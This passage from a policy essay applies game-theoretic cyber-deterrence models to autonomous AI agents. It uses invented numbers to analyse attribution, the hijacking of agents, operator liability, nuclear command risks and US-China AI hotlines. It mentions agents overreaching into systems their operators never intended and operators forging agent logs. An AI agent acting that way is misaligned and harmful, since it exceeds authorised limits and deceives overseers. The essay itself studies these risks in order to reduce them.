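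When a defender is unsure who attacked it, each attacker's behavior also affects the others. If one attacks more often, it becomes the main suspect and the others attract less suspicion, so they attack more often too. A defender that concentrates on its worst enemy may therefore encourage others to attack.

Better detection can weaken deterrence. In an example with invented numbers, Israel and Saudi Arabia each have a one-in-three chance of an opportunity to attack Iran. Iran then becomes better at detecting Israeli attacks, but the additional attacks it detects appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

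| Attacker | Chance that Iran notices nothing | Chance that evidence points to Israel | Chance that evidence points to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after it | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran gains 1/4 from hitting the right country and loses 3/4 from hitting the wrong one, so it retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure. Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Evidence pointing to Israel is right 76% of the time, and evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always right. Both figures are above 75%, so Iran retaliates against whichever country the evidence points to, which deters each country from attacking when it has little to gain.

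After the improvement, if Israel and Saudi Arabia kept attacking at the same rates, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia would be right only 38% of the time. Iran therefore stops acting on that evidence, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. This makes evidence pointing to Israel right only 62% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating altogether and Israel also attacks at every opportunity. The chance of an attack in any one period rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran misses fewer attacks.

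Seeking more certainty can also weaken deterrence, even with a single suspect. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States sometimes retaliates for apparent attacks from North Korean servers. It then learns of a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When the code is missing, analysts suspect a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often. The code turns up too rarely to make up for this, so North Korea attacks in 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%.

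In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks whose authors the defender can correctly identify. For AI agents, this means that evidence about an attack's author can be more useful than another way of detecting the attack.

### When the suspect may be an unwilling host

Baliga and colleagues don't model hijacking, so extending their argument to it is an inference. In their model, a state that identifies the attacker knows whom to punish. If an agent was hijacked, State B might be certain who operated it and still not know who chose the attack.

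Suppose State A deliberately launches eight attacks on State B, and State C hijacks State A's agents to launch four more. State B detects six of the deliberate attacks but only one of the hijackings, because State C hides its work better. Six of the seven attacks that State B traces to State A's agents, or 86%, are therefore deliberate. If State B installs a sensor that catches every attack by those agents, the share falls to eight out of twelve, or 67%. If State B punishes State A only when it is at least 75% sure that an attack was deliberate, the better detection would lead it to stop. State A and State C would then both have more reason to attack, and attacks by either state would make the other's harder to punish.

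In the model, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate a rival that is already aggressive or easy to identify, because the defender readily believes evidence against that rival. By the same reasoning, State C should prefer to hijack an agent with recognisable tools and an operator with a bad reputation.

When an agent overreaches, State B sees an attack that nobody decided to make, which resembles a false alarm. If State A kept its agents under tighter control, State B could be more confident that any remaining attacks were intended. That would help a state that only wants to spy, but a state that sometimes wants to attack might prefer a reputation for unreliable agents.

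The operator can also influence the evidence, whereas signals in the model arise by chance. State A can disclose its log, withhold it or forge it. Baliga and colleagues leave communication between attackers and defenders for later work, but they expect each attacker to say only what makes retaliation against it less likely. State A has that incentive to accuse State C whether or not the accusation is true.

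### State B's choice

Let *p* be the probability that State A intended the damage. If a correct response has a benefit for State B and a wrong one has a cost, the expected result of responding is *p* × benefit − (1 − *p*) × cost. Responding is better than doing nothing when:

*p* > cost ÷ (benefit + cost)

With a benefit of 1 for punishing an intended attack and a loss of 3 for punishing an unintended one, the threshold is 75%, as in Iran's case. The earlier Bayesian calculation gave a probability of about 60% that State A intended the damage, assuming it could have forged its log. A response would then have an expected result of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so State B shouldn't punish State A for an intended attack. To reach 75%, State B would need new evidence that was twice as likely to exist if State A had intended the damage as if it hadn't.

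The threshold depends on the response. These figures are also invented.

| Response | Benefit if right | Cost if wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly condemn the attack as deliberate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Disable a server at State A's cyber command | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Fire missiles at the cyber command | 2 | 38 | 95% |

At 60%, State B could justify the condemnation but neither of the stronger responses. But Baliga and colleagues show that having a weaker weapon available can weaken deterrence, because a defender may be tempted to use it when unsure, and attackers who expect this have less to fear. In their model a more destructive weapon always helps, though they acknowledge that it leaves out some objections, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

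The formula also treats the attack as a single event. If punishing State A would discourage later attacks, State B should count that as part of the benefit. A benefit of 2 with a cost of 3 lowers the threshold to 60%, about equal to State B's estimate. A government that wants to retaliate could easily persuade itself that the benefit is this large, so it should set the figures before an attack.

In the model, a defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, because otherwise it tends to retaliate too little after an attack to deter the next one. The best policy can still involve retaliating less when the evidence is weak. In one example, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time after either weak or strong evidence. With the best commitment, it retaliates 75% of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan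 that Works*, by the same three scholars, advises governments to respond aggressively when they have the right information and accept that they can't deter or answer every attack.

### Three policies

State B could announce that it will punish operators only when their intention is proven. It could adopt strict liability, which would make operators liable for any damage their agents do, whatever the cause. Or it could hold them liable unless they disclose reliable records that clear them. "Punish" here means imposing any penalty the law allows.

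The choice affects how carefully State A secures its agents. Suppose good security costs State A 1 unit and lowers the chance of a hijacking from 20% to 5%. Punishment would cost State A 20 units, and repairing the port 8.

| Policy | Expected cost of a hijacking without good security | With good security | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only proven intention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 4 | 1 | 3 |
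| Open records excuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open records excuse punishment but not repair | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Security is worth buying only if it saves more than 1. State A may have its own reasons to protect its agents, but two of these versions give it no further incentive. An operator that could escape all liability by opening its records would have a good reason to keep records but little reason to prevent hijackings.

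Punishing only proven intention gives the best protection to real victims of hijacking, although at a threshold of 75% confidence, up to a quarter of the states punished would not have intended the attack. State C would gain little by hijacking State A's agent unless it could also make the damage look intended. But State A would have more reason to falsely claim hijacking, since it would only have to create enough doubt to keep State B's confidence below the threshold.

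Under strict liability, State A would gain nothing from a false claim, but State C would have its strongest incentive to hijack, because any successful hijacking could get a rival punished. In the port case, where the probability of hijacking was 36%, this policy would carry a substantial risk of punishing a victim.

Baliga and colleagues criticise Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's related proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, so the policy would increase the danger of punishing an innocent state. Holding a state liable for its own agents is better targeted, but it still doesn't distinguish an intended attack from a hijacking.

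Holding operators responsible unless they open their records could help State B make that distinction. Suppose 80% of states that intended an attack would refuse to open their records, but only 20% of other operators would. A refusal would then raise the probability that State A intended the damage from 60% to about 86%, which is above State B's threshold. If 60% of the other operators also refused, to protect unrelated secrets, the probability would rise only to about 67%. The policy therefore depends on giving innocent operators a safe way to show a few relevant entries to an examiner they trust.

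State C would have less reason to hijack an agent if the agent's records might expose the hijacking, but more reason to destroy those records. A poor state might not be able to afford reliable logs, and a secretive one might refuse to open its logs even when they would clear it. Either state could then be punished even though it was the victim of a hijacking. A genuine log may not include an officer's order, so opening its records shouldn't protect State A if other evidence establishes that it intended the attack.

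The best of these policies requires State A to repair the damage whatever the cause, but excuses it from punishment if reliable records support its account. This keeps some incentive for security without letting State C use State B to punish State A. A hijacked operator would still pay for part of another state's attack, at least until it could recover the money from the hijacker. State B would have to announce the policy before an attack, because State A can't create a reliable record afterwards. State B should also expect other governments to apply the policy to its own agents.

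### How often cyber operations coerce or escalate

Sceptics doubt that threats matter this much in cyberspace, because cyber operations rarely force concessions or lead to war. The political scientists Valeriano and Jensen found that operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 produced political concessions only 4% of the time, usually with the help of sanctions or military threats. NotPetya caused billions of dollars in losses worldwide in 2017, yet no government treated it as a reason for war. Russia's most important cyber operation in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine disrupted military communications only temporarily, and Russia's conventional weapons did far more damage.

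One reason is that cyberattacks depend on secrecy. If State A threatens to shut down a port, State B may look for the hidden access and remove it. If State A says nothing, State B doesn't know there is a threat. Agents could increase the damage State A can do, but they don't solve this problem.

One exception came in 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. This was apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat directly with military force. The strike happened during wider fighting, so it doesn't show that a cyberattack alone would start a war.

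The sceptics' evidence is good reason to doubt that State B would go to war over shipping schedules. It is less reassuring about rare accidents, because people chose each step in most of the operations it covers. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by the research institute IAPS, warns that autonomous agents could also intensify cyber competition between states. That would mean more operations, and so more chances for an agent to enter a system its operator never meant to touch.

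### Speed and nuclear command systems

Such a mistake would be most dangerous in a nuclear command network. Some satellites and networks that carry nuclear orders also support conventional forces. An agent sent to disrupt conventional communications could therefore cut off nuclear ones, and the victim might think its rival was preparing a first strike. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves no time to replay the agent or examine its logs.

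US and Chinese security experts warn that an AI operation of this kind could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a September 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University also fears a chain reaction between automated systems. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

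The threshold formula is little help here because both of the harms it weighs are enormous and nobody can estimate them well. Leaders may start a nuclear war if they retaliate wrongly, or lose the forces they would retaliate with if they wrongly wait. It is safer to keep agents away from these systems than to rely on attribution after an agent has entered one.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, proposes that the US and China let only humans start AI-enabled attacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments don't use the same words for different practices. Their proposals build on a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control decisions to use nuclear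 weapons.

A rule requiring human approval would restrain the operator but not a hijacker. An officer might properly approve an agent for one network, and State C might then redirect it to another. Operators should therefore also use technical barriers that stop an agent from connecting to forbidden systems, whatever instructions it receives.

Uncertainty might sometimes prevent escalation. Baliga and colleagues suggest that if a defender secretly retaliates against the wrong state, that state may not know whom to hit back, so the exchange could stop there. They offer this as an idea for future work, and it wouldn't apply if State B retaliated openly.

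### Crisis hotlines

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements from the two governments, which also planned further talks by the end of November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

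A hotline is useful only if somebody with authority answers it. The United States and Russia extended their Cold War hotline arrangements to cyber incidents in 2013, but in 2024 the Kremlin said the line was not in use. A channel between Washington and Beijing wouldn't help in an incident that involved only other countries.

Jiang's proposed military hotline would let a government say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. An attacker could say the same, so State B should rely most on messages it can check immediately. State A could identify the machines its agent was using, send the agent a command to stop, and tell the port which access to close. If the agent stopped and the access was where State A said it was, State B would have less reason to retaliate that night. It still wouldn't know who had intended the damage, because State A could have ordered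 the attack and called once the port was down.
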